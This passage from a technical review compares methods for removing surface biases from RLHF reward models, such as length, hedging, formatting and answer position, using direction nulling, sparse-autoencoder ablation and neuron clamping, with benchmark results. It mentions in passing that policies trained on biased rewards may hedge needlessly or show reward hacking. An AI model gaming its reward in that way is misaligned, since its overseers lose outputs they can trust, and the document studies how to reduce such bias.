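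Some features are also legitimate evidence. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not". They found that removing a necessary feature from the representation significantly hurt performance. Length can be either kind of feature, because padding doesn't improve an answer but a proof must be long enough to include its steps.

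Finally, the guarantee covers only the data used to estimate the direction. He et al. note that equal means on that sample don't automatically carry over to new data, and Ravfogel et al. assume that the test data come from the same distribution. Even within one dataset, the guarantee applies only to overall averages, so a classifier can still recover gender among the nurses in a set of biographies that is guarded for gender as a whole. The guarantee for a direction estimated on mathematics answers therefore doesn't extend to essays, where its effect has to be tested.

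### Length in answers to mathematics problems

Fein and colleagues reduced the risk of a contaminated direction by holding correctness fixed. Their padding test uses problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and the direction p separates verbose correct answers from concise correct ones. The wrong answers in the test are about as long as the concise correct ones.

Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training pipeline. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is the older DeBERTa model. The table shows how often each one scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after nulling at α = 1.

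| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Verbose correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The AllenAI model improved the most. Padding a correct answer lowered its accuracy by 25 points before the edit and by 6.4 points after it. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise answers hardly changed in any of the four newer models, which suggests that p contained little of the information they use to recognize a correct solution.

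Nulling the direction raised the scores of verbose answers in all four newer models and lowered them in DeBERTa, reflecting the change of sign in w·p described above. The newer models apparently penalized verbosity because their training data had been overcorrected. Fixing the data can therefore overshoot, just as an edit can, and here a later edit partly reversed the overcorrection.

The edit worked as intended, even though DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell by 37 points. Before the edit, the model picked the right answer 83.7 percent of the time because the right answer was the long one. Without that cue, it does no better than chance, because an edit at the head can't add mathematical ability that the earlier layers lack.

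The test includes concise correct, verbose correct and ordinary wrong answers, but no verbose wrong ones. In the two-axis example, the long wrong answer exposed the original bias. The narrowing gap between the two columns is good evidence that padding a correct answer now matters less, but the test doesn't directly measure how the edited models score long wrong answers.

### Hedged answers

The hedging direction separates "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" from "The answer is", with the question and answer held constant. Fein and colleagues tested it on GSM8K in multiple-choice form, the general-knowledge test MMLU, PlausibleQA and BigBench. They estimated the direction from 500 questions in each of the first three and 1,172 in BigBench, and kept the rest for testing.

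Before the edit, hedging a correct answer reduced the models' average accuracy by 9.4 to 30.6 points. Afterward the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Skywork-Llama-8B's results on MMLU show more of what changed:

| Preference of Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct answer over direct wrong answer | 46.3 | 73.0 |
| Hedged wrong answer over direct wrong answer | 2.4 | 47.1 |
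| Direct over hedged correct answer, on questions the model gets right | 99.7 | 65.4 |
| Direct over hedged correct answer, on questions the model gets wrong | 98.6 | 33.7 |

Before the edit, the model almost always preferred the direct version of an answer, whether or not it could identify the correct answer itself. Afterward, it usually preferred the direct version on questions it could answer and the hedged version on those it couldn't. Nulling equalizes only the average scores of hedged and direct answers. Differences between individual questions remain along other directions and evidently carry some information about what the model knows. But on the GSM8K questions it got wrong, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct version 60.8 percent of the time.

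The edit also makes Skywork-Llama-8B score a needlessly hedged correct answer above a plain one on about a third of the MMLU questions it can answer. The model almost never did this before. A policy trained on these scores might learn to hedge unnecessarily.

The hedging direction had some effect outside these question sets. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases from RewardBench 2 in which the edit changed the preferred response. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.40 for the responses that the original models preferred and 3.29 for those that the edited models preferred. The direction therefore tracks expressed uncertainty on new text, but the ratings don't measure whether the more hesitant responses were better.

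### Stated confidence and the strength of the edit

Fein and colleagues also tested stated confidence by appending "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recording which version each reward model scored highest. They computed the rank correlation between the top-scoring level and whether the model could pick out the correct answer on its own. A well-calibrated model should score the high-confidence version highest on questions it gets right and the low-confidence version highest on the others. The edit removes one direction for each confidence level.

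| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | **0.386** | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | **0.146** | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | **0.332** | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | **0.353** | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | **0.037** |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half for both Llama-based models. Half-strength removal worked best for AllenAI-Llama-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the change of 0.003 at half strength was smaller than the margin of error. DeBERTa's correlation stayed close to zero throughout.

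Fein and colleagues suggest that in a strongly biased model the directions mostly capture a tendency to reward high confidence indiscriminately, while in a better-calibrated model they also capture the model's actual uncertainty. The second case is like the contaminated direction (0.6, 0.8), where removal worked at half strength but not at full strength.

The collapse at α = 1.5 occurs because the edit reverses the sign of the head's component along p. The edited component is (1 − α)(w·p), which at α = 1.5 is −0.5 times the original. A model that rewarded confident statements now penalizes them at half the original strength. It does so whether or not the statements are correct, so the penalty predicts correctness no better than the reward did.

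An engineer therefore can't take α = 1 as a safe default, and choosing a better value requires questions with known answers. This makes the edit slightly more work than it appears, but still far less work than retraining. Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer uses held-out preference pairs to choose the strength, with a limit on how much accuracy can be lost.

### The position of an answer in a list

In the multiple-choice test of position bias, Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four. An unbiased model would score zero. On GSM8K, nulling reduced DeBERTa's standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The newer models were less biased before the edit, and it helped them less. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 10.8 to 7.9 on GSM8K but rose from 6.1 to 7.5 on BigBench, and Skywork-Llama-8B changed very little on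 any of the four datasets.

A free-form version listed the options in a sentence within the user's question, with the correct one either first or last. DeBERTa's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 37.2 points between the two orders before the edit and 8.7 points after it. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference fell only from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

Nulling works less well for position bias than for hedging, perhaps because the two biases arise differently. A hedge is a property of the response, and the network can represent it separately from whether the answer is right. The order of the options may instead affect how well earlier layers identify the right answer. The error would then reach the head as a mistaken judgment of correctness, with no separate position component to remove. Linear removal also worked poorly on agreement with the user, which is why Fein and colleagues class it as a high-complexity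 bias.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

An edit that removes a bias might also damage the reward model's general judgment. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1 percent before any edit. It was still 70.1 percent after the hedging edit, but fell to 69.3 percent after the length edit, after the position edit, and after removing length, position, hedging and stated confidence together.

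The length edit lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but the loss varied by model. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which gained the most on verbose mathematics answers, fell from 79.8 to 77.9 percent, and DeBERTa fell from 26.4 to 24.2 percent. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models stayed within 0.1 points of their original accuracy.

Fein and colleagues report that every edit was "non-inferior" to the original, meaning that the data rule out an average loss of 5 points or more. They chose this margin to match the spread among the five best models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It is rather generous, because an edit could pass and still drop the best model to about fifth place. The measured losses are more reassuring than the formal result.

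Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, but the edits also changed the size of the differences. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the combined edit reduced the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 10.68 points to 5.52, while accuracy stayed at 85.4 percent. The size of these gaps matters in reinforcement learning. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying all rewards by a constant c has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty β by c, so halving the gaps is roughly like doubling the penalty. A policy trained with the edited model at the same β would drift less from its starting point, and might show fewer signs of reward hacking only because the optimization was weaker. A fair comparison would rescale the edited rewards or adjust β.

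### What it means to call a reward model "length-biased"

The four newer reward models penalize verbosity on the GSM8K test, but their scores rise with length on RewardBench 2. The table gives the rank correlation between score and length over all RewardBench 2 responses, before and after nulling the direction estimated on GSM8K.

| Reward model | Effect of padding on GSM8K accuracy before the edit (points) | Correlation on RewardBench 2, before → after |
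|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | 0.465 → 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 0.267 → 0.305 |

DeBERTa favors length on both measures, and removing a direction found on school mathematics eliminated nearly all of the correlation between reward and length on a broad benchmark. This is strong evidence that the direction is not specific to mathematics. For the newer models, Fein and colleagues regard the small increases in correlation as the intended result, because the edit undoes a penalty on length. An engineer aiming for zero correlation on RewardBench 2 would conclude that the same edit made the problem worse.

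The two measurements are compatible. The GSM8K test changes the length of one answer while keeping its correctness the same, whereas the RewardBench 2 correlation compares responses that differ in many ways besides length, including quality. Suppose a model's score is quality minus 0.1 times length, and quality in some dataset rises by 0.3 for each unit of length. The score then rises by 0.2 per unit of length, even though the model penalizes length.

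Pooling different prompts can have the same effect. For example, two replies to a greeting might be 10 and 20 words long and score 1 and 0, while two essays of 400 and 500 words score 6 and 5. The shorter response scores higher for each prompt, but the rank correlation between length and score over all four is 0.6. A policy never chooses between a greeting and an essay, so the essays' higher scores as a group don't affect what it learns. Something like this may be happening in the AllenAI model. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, its scores had a slightly negative average correlation with length (−0.061).

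Lamparth and colleagues formally define a reward's linear reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the reward, fitted on a given distribution of prompts and responses. These coefficients depend on the reward model, the features included in the approximation and the distribution. Removing the reliance on length for one distribution can therefore leave a reliance on length for another, including the distribution that a policy produces during training.

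Calling a reward model "length-biased" is therefore incomplete without saying what was compared. AllenAI-Llama-8B undervalues padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and it tends to score longer responses higher across a mixed benchmark. The first is clearly a fault, since a wrong answer outscores a correct one. The second may not be a fault. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether the true correlation between human preference and length is zero, because people often favor detailed answers and sometimes explicitly ask for them.

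## Experiments that ablate features and neurons in earlier layers

The hidden state that reaches the reward head already reflects the network's evaluation of the response. An edit in an earlier layer could stop bold type or length from influencing that evaluation at all, but its effect on the score is harder to predict because every later layer processes the changed state. Two methods from 2026 make such edits without retraining the reward model. SteerRM removes features found by a sparse autoencoder, and CIRM holds selected neurons at constant values.

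### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

A hidden state mixes many pieces of information, and its individual entries rarely stand for anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version used by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, an encoder computes

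z = TopK(W(h − b)),

where h is the hidden state, W is a learned matrix, b is a learned vector, and TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The entry z_j is the strength of feature j. A decoder then rebuilds the state as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M,

where each d_j is a learned direction. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ. Since only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to respond to one recognizable thing, though nothing in the training loss requires this.

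Ablating feature j means setting z_j to zero, which removes z_j d_j from the rebuilt state. Let g be the gradient of the reward score with respect to the hidden state, which measures how fast the score changes in each direction. For a small edit, the score changes by about

−z_j (d_j·g).

If a feature for bold type has strength 3 at some token and d_j·g is 0.2, zeroing the feature lowers the score by about 0.6. Zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. At the reward head, g is w and the formula is exact. In earlier layers, g differs from one response to the next, and the formula can be badly wrong for a large edit.

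The rebuilt state ĥ also differs from the original state h by an error e = h − ĥ. An engineer can keep this error by subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from h, which is how *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines ablation. Replacing h with the edited reconstruction discards e, so the score can change even if the engineer zeroes no features.

### SteerRM and the preference for Markdown

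In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward models' preference for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then delete the markup without changing the wording. Filtering left 500 pairs, divided equally among code, mathematics, reasoning and chat.

The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with 131,072 features per layer. For each feature, Sun and colleagues averaged its strength over the tokens of a response and subtracted the plain-text average from the Markdown average. They then computed a "strength-stability" score,

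score = μ / (σ + ε),

where μ is the mean difference over the 500 pairs, σ is its spread, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ε is a small constant. A feature with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 scores about 4. One with μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.6 scores only 1.5, because it responds strongly to some Markdown answers and hardly at all to others.

SteerRM selects the ten highest-scoring features from layers 0 to 9. It excludes later layers because the SAEs were trained on an ordinary language model and did not reconstruct the reward model's states accurately there. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM encodes the state at each token except special markers, zeroes the selected features and replaces the original state with the decoded result. This increases computation by 10 to 15 percent.

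Some of the features are easy to recognize, such as one in layer 3 that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type. Others mix formatting with subject matter, such as a feature for the headings and code blocks of software documentation. Accuracy on code questions rose by 1.3 points on average after these were removed, even though removing them could have harmed the assessment of code.

The main test was RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer is better formatted in the Easy split, both answers have the same formatting in the Normal split, and the incorrect answer is better formatted in the Hard split. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit. Fein and colleagues also tested AllenAI-Llama-8B, while the Skywork model is an older one.

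| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B-Base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
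| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the Hard split and fell by 5.1 on the Easy split. Overall accuracy improved by less than half a point. The edit mainly reduced the advantage of good formatting, which raises accuracy when the formatted answer is wrong and lowers it when that answer is right. Most of that advantage remained, as the average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy only fell from 42 points to 29 or 30.

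Normal accuracy fell in all six models, by up to 2.2 points, though Sun and colleagues describe it as stable because the average change was only 1.0 point. Losing a formatting shortcut can't explain the drop, because the two answers in the Normal split have the same formatting. The edit seems to slightly reduce the model's ability to judge content.

The method also worked on a reward model built on Gemma 2, using a different set of SAEs. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1 to 44.8 percent, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 83.3 percent, and Normal accuracy hardly changed.

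### Reconstruction without ablation

An important control would be to rebuild the hidden states without zeroing any features. Sun and colleagues did this one layer at a time, but only to measure how far the scores moved. In layers 0 to 9, the average shift was between 0.65 and 1.14 points. Such shifts can change which response wins only if the two responses in a pair shift by different amounts. They report no RM-Bench accuracy for reconstruction alone, or for zeroing ten random features.

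The ablated features probably cause most of the change in accuracy, though the evidence is indirect and comes from a test of how many pairs the method needs. With 100 pairs instead of 500, four of the ten features the method chose for the Skywork model were different. It still rebuilt the hidden states, but Hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2, and Easy accuracy fell by 0.9 instead of 5.0. If reconstruction caused most of the original effect, replacing four features should not have reduced it this much, unless the new features were in different layers.

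The same test shows how much the result depends on the selection. With 100 pairs, which Sun and colleagues consider enough, the overall average was comparable to the default, but the Hard split score was not. Most of the benefit is supposed to be on the Hard split. With only 50 pairs, the overall average fell by 3.9 points.

Selecting features from 500 RM-Bench pairs instead of synthetic ones raised Hard accuracy by 13.2 points. Seven of the ten features were the same, which suggests the method doesn't rely on quirks of GPT-4.1 mini's writing. The larger gain is less convincing because the selection examples came from the test benchmark.

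### Using the same features in another reward model

All six reward models in the main experiment are based on Llama-3.1-8B, so Sun and colleagues could select features on the Skywork model and remove them from the other five. The table compares average RM-Bench accuracy after removing the features selected on each model itself and after removing those selected on Skywork.

| Reward model | Unedited (%) | Own features removed (%) | Skywork's features removed (%) |
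|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 69.5 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| URM | 70.5 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B-Base | 69.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 70.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Tulu | 66.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 |

Hard accuracy rose in all five models, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence of strong transfer. But overall accuracy fell in every model except URM, a fine-tuned version of the Skywork model.

In Tulu, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent while Easy accuracy fell from 91.9 to 54.2. The edited model was more accurate when the correct answer was the plain one, so the edit turned a preference for formatting into a mild preference against it. Normal accuracy also fell, from 73.8 to 63.4 percent, so the model lost some of its ability to judge content. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses these features to assess clarity or structure. Each reward model learns its own use for the features,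 though they may detect the same markup in every Llama-based model.

They also tested the method on politeness, using 200 pairs of plain-text answers to mathematics and coding questions. GPT-4.1 mini added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers, which lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent. Removing politeness features raised it to 66.0 percent. The result is promising, but each change amounts to only about ten pairs. Scoring the original answers with the edited model would have shown whether the edit counteracted politeness or just improved accuracy slightly overall.

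### Subtracting a constant and projecting out a direction

Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a simpler edit that uses no SAE. For each target layer, they averaged the difference between the Markdown and plain-text hidden states and subtracted this vector d from every response's hidden states:

h' = h − d.

The results were terrible:

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
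|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| QRM | 46.8 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 47.6 |
| URM | 20.3 | 54.2 | 80.9 | 51.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B-Base | 43.1 | 48.7 | 55.7 | 49.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 65.1 | 60.9 | 52.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | 53.9 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 49.0 |

Skywork-Reward and URM came to strongly prefer plain text, while QRM and Tulu performed close to chance on every split. Sun and colleagues conclude that d mixes formatting with content quality, and that separating the two with an SAE is "a prerequisite for effective debiasing".

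Fein and colleagues also used a difference of means, but their edits at the reward head lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy by less than a point. The results are compatible because subtracting a constant and projecting out a direction are different operations. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) give formulas for both operations and prove that projection is a special case of LEACE, the minimal linear erasure method, when the hidden states have mean zero and uncorrelated entries of equal variance.

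At the reward head, subtracting a constant does nothing to the ranking. The difference between two scores becomes

w·(h(A) − d) − w·(h(B) − d) = w·(h(A) − h(B)),

exactly as before. The same shift can therefore neither correct a bias nor damage accuracy there. In an earlier layer it can change rankings, but only because later layers respond nonlinearly to the shifted states.

Subtracting d from every response also fails to make formatted and plain responses alike. Suppose Markdown answers average 3 along the formatting direction and plain answers average 1, so the difference is 2. Subtracting 2 from both gives 1 and −1, which are still 2 apart, and the plain answers now lie below the range of ordinary plain text. Projection sets both averages to 0. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove that when only one group is edited, a constant shift is the smallest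 edit that equalizes the two averages. Here that would mean shifting only the Markdown answers.

Repeating the shift at several layers makes the problem worse. Each transformer layer mostly adds to its input, so a shift made in one layer carries over into the next. If the averages stayed at 3 and 1 throughout an unedited network, subtracting 2 at each of five layers would leave −7 and −9. Projecting out the same direction five times would still leave 0 and 0, because the first projection leaves nothing to remove. Llama-based models also rescale the hidden state before each stage of computation, so a large shift shared by all responses shrinks everything else, including whatever represents quality.

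*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) points out that calculating the shifts for all layers from an unedited network ignores that each layer feeds the next. Calculating them in sequence, so that each shift accounts for the earlier ones, worked better.

Unlike the constant shift, SteerRM's edit uses an SAE and subtracts a feature's contribution only where the feature is active, in proportion to its strength. It therefore leaves a plain paragraph with no formatting features mostly unchanged, while the constant shift changes that paragraph as much as it changes a bulleted list.

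The experiment therefore shows that subtracting a full-strength constant at several layers is a bad edit, but not that an SAE is necessary. Fein and colleagues edited only the last layer and didn't test Markdown, so their results don't show that an SAE is unnecessary. A fair comparison would project out the formatting direction from the same six reward models, both at the head and at the layers SteerRM edits, with the strength chosen on separate examples. This would take little extra work, since the 500 pairs already exist.

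### CIRM and neurons that track surface attributes

Shinoda and colleagues avoid the need for an SAE by editing individual neurons, the single numbers that a layer computes along the way. They call the method Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM). It targets five attributes that a program can measure:

- the number of characters in the response
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt
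- the number of exclamation marks
- the number of double asterisks, which mark bold type

The researchers ran 500 RewardBench examples through each reward model and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. For each attribute, they ranked neurons by their Spearman correlation with it, which measures how closely two rankings agree, and selected the k neurons with the most positive correlations and the k with the most negative. An automated search chose k for each attribute. This selected about 21,500 neurons (1.7 percent of the total) in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 1,900 (0.085 percent) in the larger FsfairX.

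CIRM then fixes each selected neuron at its median over the 500 examples, regardless of the response. This is closer to projection than to subtracting a constant, because a neuron with the same value for every response no longer carries information about how the responses differ.

The justification comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the paths by which a cause affects an outcome. Let x be a prompt and response together, m(x) the activations of the selected neurons, and r(x, m) the score. The usual comparison,

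r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)),

is the total effect of replacing one response with the other. CIRM instead computes the controlled direct effect,

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*),

where m* holds the medians. This is the difference that remains when the selected neurons cannot vary.

Suppose the score is content plus half of m. A polished wrong answer with content 2 and m = 4 scores 4, while a plain correct answer with content 3 and m = 1 scores 3.5. Holding m at 2 for both changes the scores to 3 and 4, so the correct answer ranks higher. Any constant would give the same ranking in this example, but the choice matters in a real network because the neurons interact with the rest of the computation. Shinoda and colleagues got better results with medians than with zeros or copying one response's activations into the other.

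The controlled direct effect compares content alone only if the selected neurons carry only style and style affects the score only through them. Rank correlation guarantees neither condition. The 500 examples are ordinary responses, in which length and quality vary together, so a neuron that tracks thoroughness will also correlate with length. SteerRM's pairs avoid this problem because both versions have the same wording. Information about length can also reach the score through the neurons that CIRM does not edit, which are more than 98 percent of the total.

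### CIRM beside a length penalty

The table compares CIRM with the penalty of 0.001 points per character described earlier. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Reward model and correction | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 88.96 | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 |
| GRM, CIRM | 89.13 | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 68.55 |
| GRM, length penalty | 89.13 | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 |
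| FsfairX, none | 86.68 | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 86.80 | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 89.67 | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 |

The length penalty matches or beats CIRM on both overall scores. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the penalty's trade-off, which is lower accuracy when the better answer is longer. CIRM does avoid this, but largely by changing very little. On RewardBench pairs where the preferred response was shorter, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.93 to 78.02 percent and GRM's from 89.34 to 89.42 percent. The reported percentages fit a subset of 1,210 pairs, which would make each gain a single pair. The length penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy on the same subset to 85.12 percent.

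CIRM also made one of its target biases slightly worse. Where the preferred response had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell from 90.68 to 89.61 percent in GRM and from 75.63 to 74.91 percent in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suspect the edits for different attributes interfere with each other.

CIRM did correct the example about autumn leaves. FsfairX's score fell to −3.1250 for the false answer but only to −3.0625 for the true one. But the false answer had originally led by only about 1/64 of a point, the smallest difference between scores of this size that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent. Almost any correction that disfavors formatting would have reversed that lead. CIRM may edit too few neurons in FsfairX to matter, and Shinoda and colleagues explain the slight fall in Hard accuracy the same way. The policy results are more favorable, with higher plain win rates in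 three of four DPO comparisons.

SteerRM has a larger effect than CIRM, but Sun and colleagues didn't compare it with a length penalty. SteerRM raised the Hard accuracy of their Gemma-based model, which is closely related to GRM, by 5.7 points and lowered its Easy accuracy by 4.3. The length penalty raised GRM's Hard accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered its Easy accuracy by 2.7. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it doesn't suggest that ablating ten SAE features works better on this benchmark than subtracting a small amount for every character.

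### Where the surface biases are

SteerRM and CIRM both found surface attributes mainly in the early layers. Most of SteerRM's 100 highest-scoring formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, but its search stopped at layer 9, so it couldn't have found any in later layers. CIRM searched all 26 layers of GRM and all 32 of FsfairX, and most of the neurons it found were also in early layers. The exception was the neurons for overlap with the prompt in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues attribute this to summarization examples in FsfairX's training data.

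This makes sense for attributes that consist of particular characters, because a network can detect two asterisks without processing the answer's meaning. Most of the neurons for length were in the query projections, which determine what the last token attends to in the rest of the text. The neurons for other attributes were often in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately.

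However, a network may detect formatting in one place and reward it in another. Removing the same early features affected both Tulu and Skywork-Reward, but by very different amounts, so much of the difference between them must lie in how later layers and the head use the information. An early edit prevents the network from detecting formatting in the usual way, even when formatting is relevant, as in a request for a table. An edit at the head changes only formatting's direct contribution to the score, so the earlier layers can still use formatting to process the answer.

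### Choosing features by what they do to the score

SteerRM and CIRM choose what to edit based on activations. Neither selection rule measures how much the reward depends on a feature or neuron, so a feature that detects Markdown perfectly could be selected even if it has no effect on the reward. CIRM does use benchmark accuracy to decide how many neurons to edit.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activation data generally can't determine the effect of an edit. If the observed hidden states never vary in some direction, two networks can give identical outputs on all of them and still respond differently when an edit moves a state in that direction. No correlation or difference of means computed from those observations can distinguish the two networks.

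These experiments ablated features and neurons in ordinary language models. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the SAE feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, while zeroing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four combinations of model and SAE, the gradient formula correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where the ablation had an effect. A linear fit to the activations was right in only 17 to 35 percent.

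The same calculation should work for a reward model. An engineer could run one backward pass per response, compute −z_j(d_j·g) for each feature at every token, and add up the results. Keeping only features that both respond to formatting and noticeably affect the score would avoid useless edits. The calculation would also give some warning of cases like Tulu, since g would differ between reward models even where the features were the same.

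### SARM, a reward model with an SAE inside

Zhang and colleagues build the SAE into the reward model, in a design called SARM. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features describe whole sentences instead of single words. They then discard all later layers and compute the reward directly from the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

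Training on about 80,000 preference pairs updates the earlier layers and the weights w but leaves the SAE's encoder fixed. SARM is therefore a new reward model rather than a repair for an existing one, but it is easy to edit after training. Because there are no later layers, multiplying the weight w_j by c changes a response's score by exactly (c − 1)w_j z_j, which is zero when feature j is inactive.

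To demonstrate this, Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, which they found using a score from SAFER, an earlier study of SAE features in reward models. Scores for the preferred responses to safety questions rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores barely moved. Removing an unwanted trait that is mixed with response quality could be harder than strengthening a wanted one, as this edit did.

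The 4-billion-parameter version of SARM scored 73.6 percent on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 71.8. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4 percent, and training the SAE on all tokens lowered it to 71.5. These results suggest that an interpretable reward model can be competitive, at least on this benchmark.

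The features also reveal some questionable preferences. One labeled "calculations and programming" has a positive weight, so SARM adds reward for technical content whether or not the calculations are right. Another, labeled "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight but also responds to a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. GPT-4o wrote the labels from examples, and an engineer who relied on the labels alone might change more than intended.

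### How well researchers can tell a good SAE from a bad one

SteerRM and SARM both depend on the quality of their SAEs, which is hard to measure because nobody knows the true features of a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six measures from SAEBench, the standard SAE test suite.

The measure closest to debiasing a reward model is spurious correlation removal. It trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as data where every doctor is male, then ablates the SAE features associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin tested it on synthetic data with known features. At the standard setting of ten ablated features, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated features, better SAEs tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). On a real language model, scores sometimes fell as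 the SAE trained for longer. A second ablation-based measure also failed, and Chanin recommends using neither. A measure based on classifying text from a few SAE features was much more reliable, though it still had trouble telling similar SAEs apart.

These faults in the measures don't prove that the SAEs are bad, but Chanin also cites evidence against SAEs themselves. Retraining the same SAE from a different random starting point reproduces only about 30 percent of its features. Random features match trained ones on several standard tests, including causal editing. Simple difference-of-means directions have also outperformed SAE features at steering language models.

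This doesn't invalidate SteerRM's RM-Bench results, which measure the reward model's choices directly, but it makes their interpretation less certain. The ten features may be one of many sets that would work about equally well, and an SAE's benchmark score is a poor predictor of whether it will find a good set. Sun and colleagues used one collection of SAEs for Llama and one for Gemma, so repeating the experiment with independently trained SAEs would show how much the gains depend on the particular SAEs used.

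## Evidence on sycophancy, the hard case

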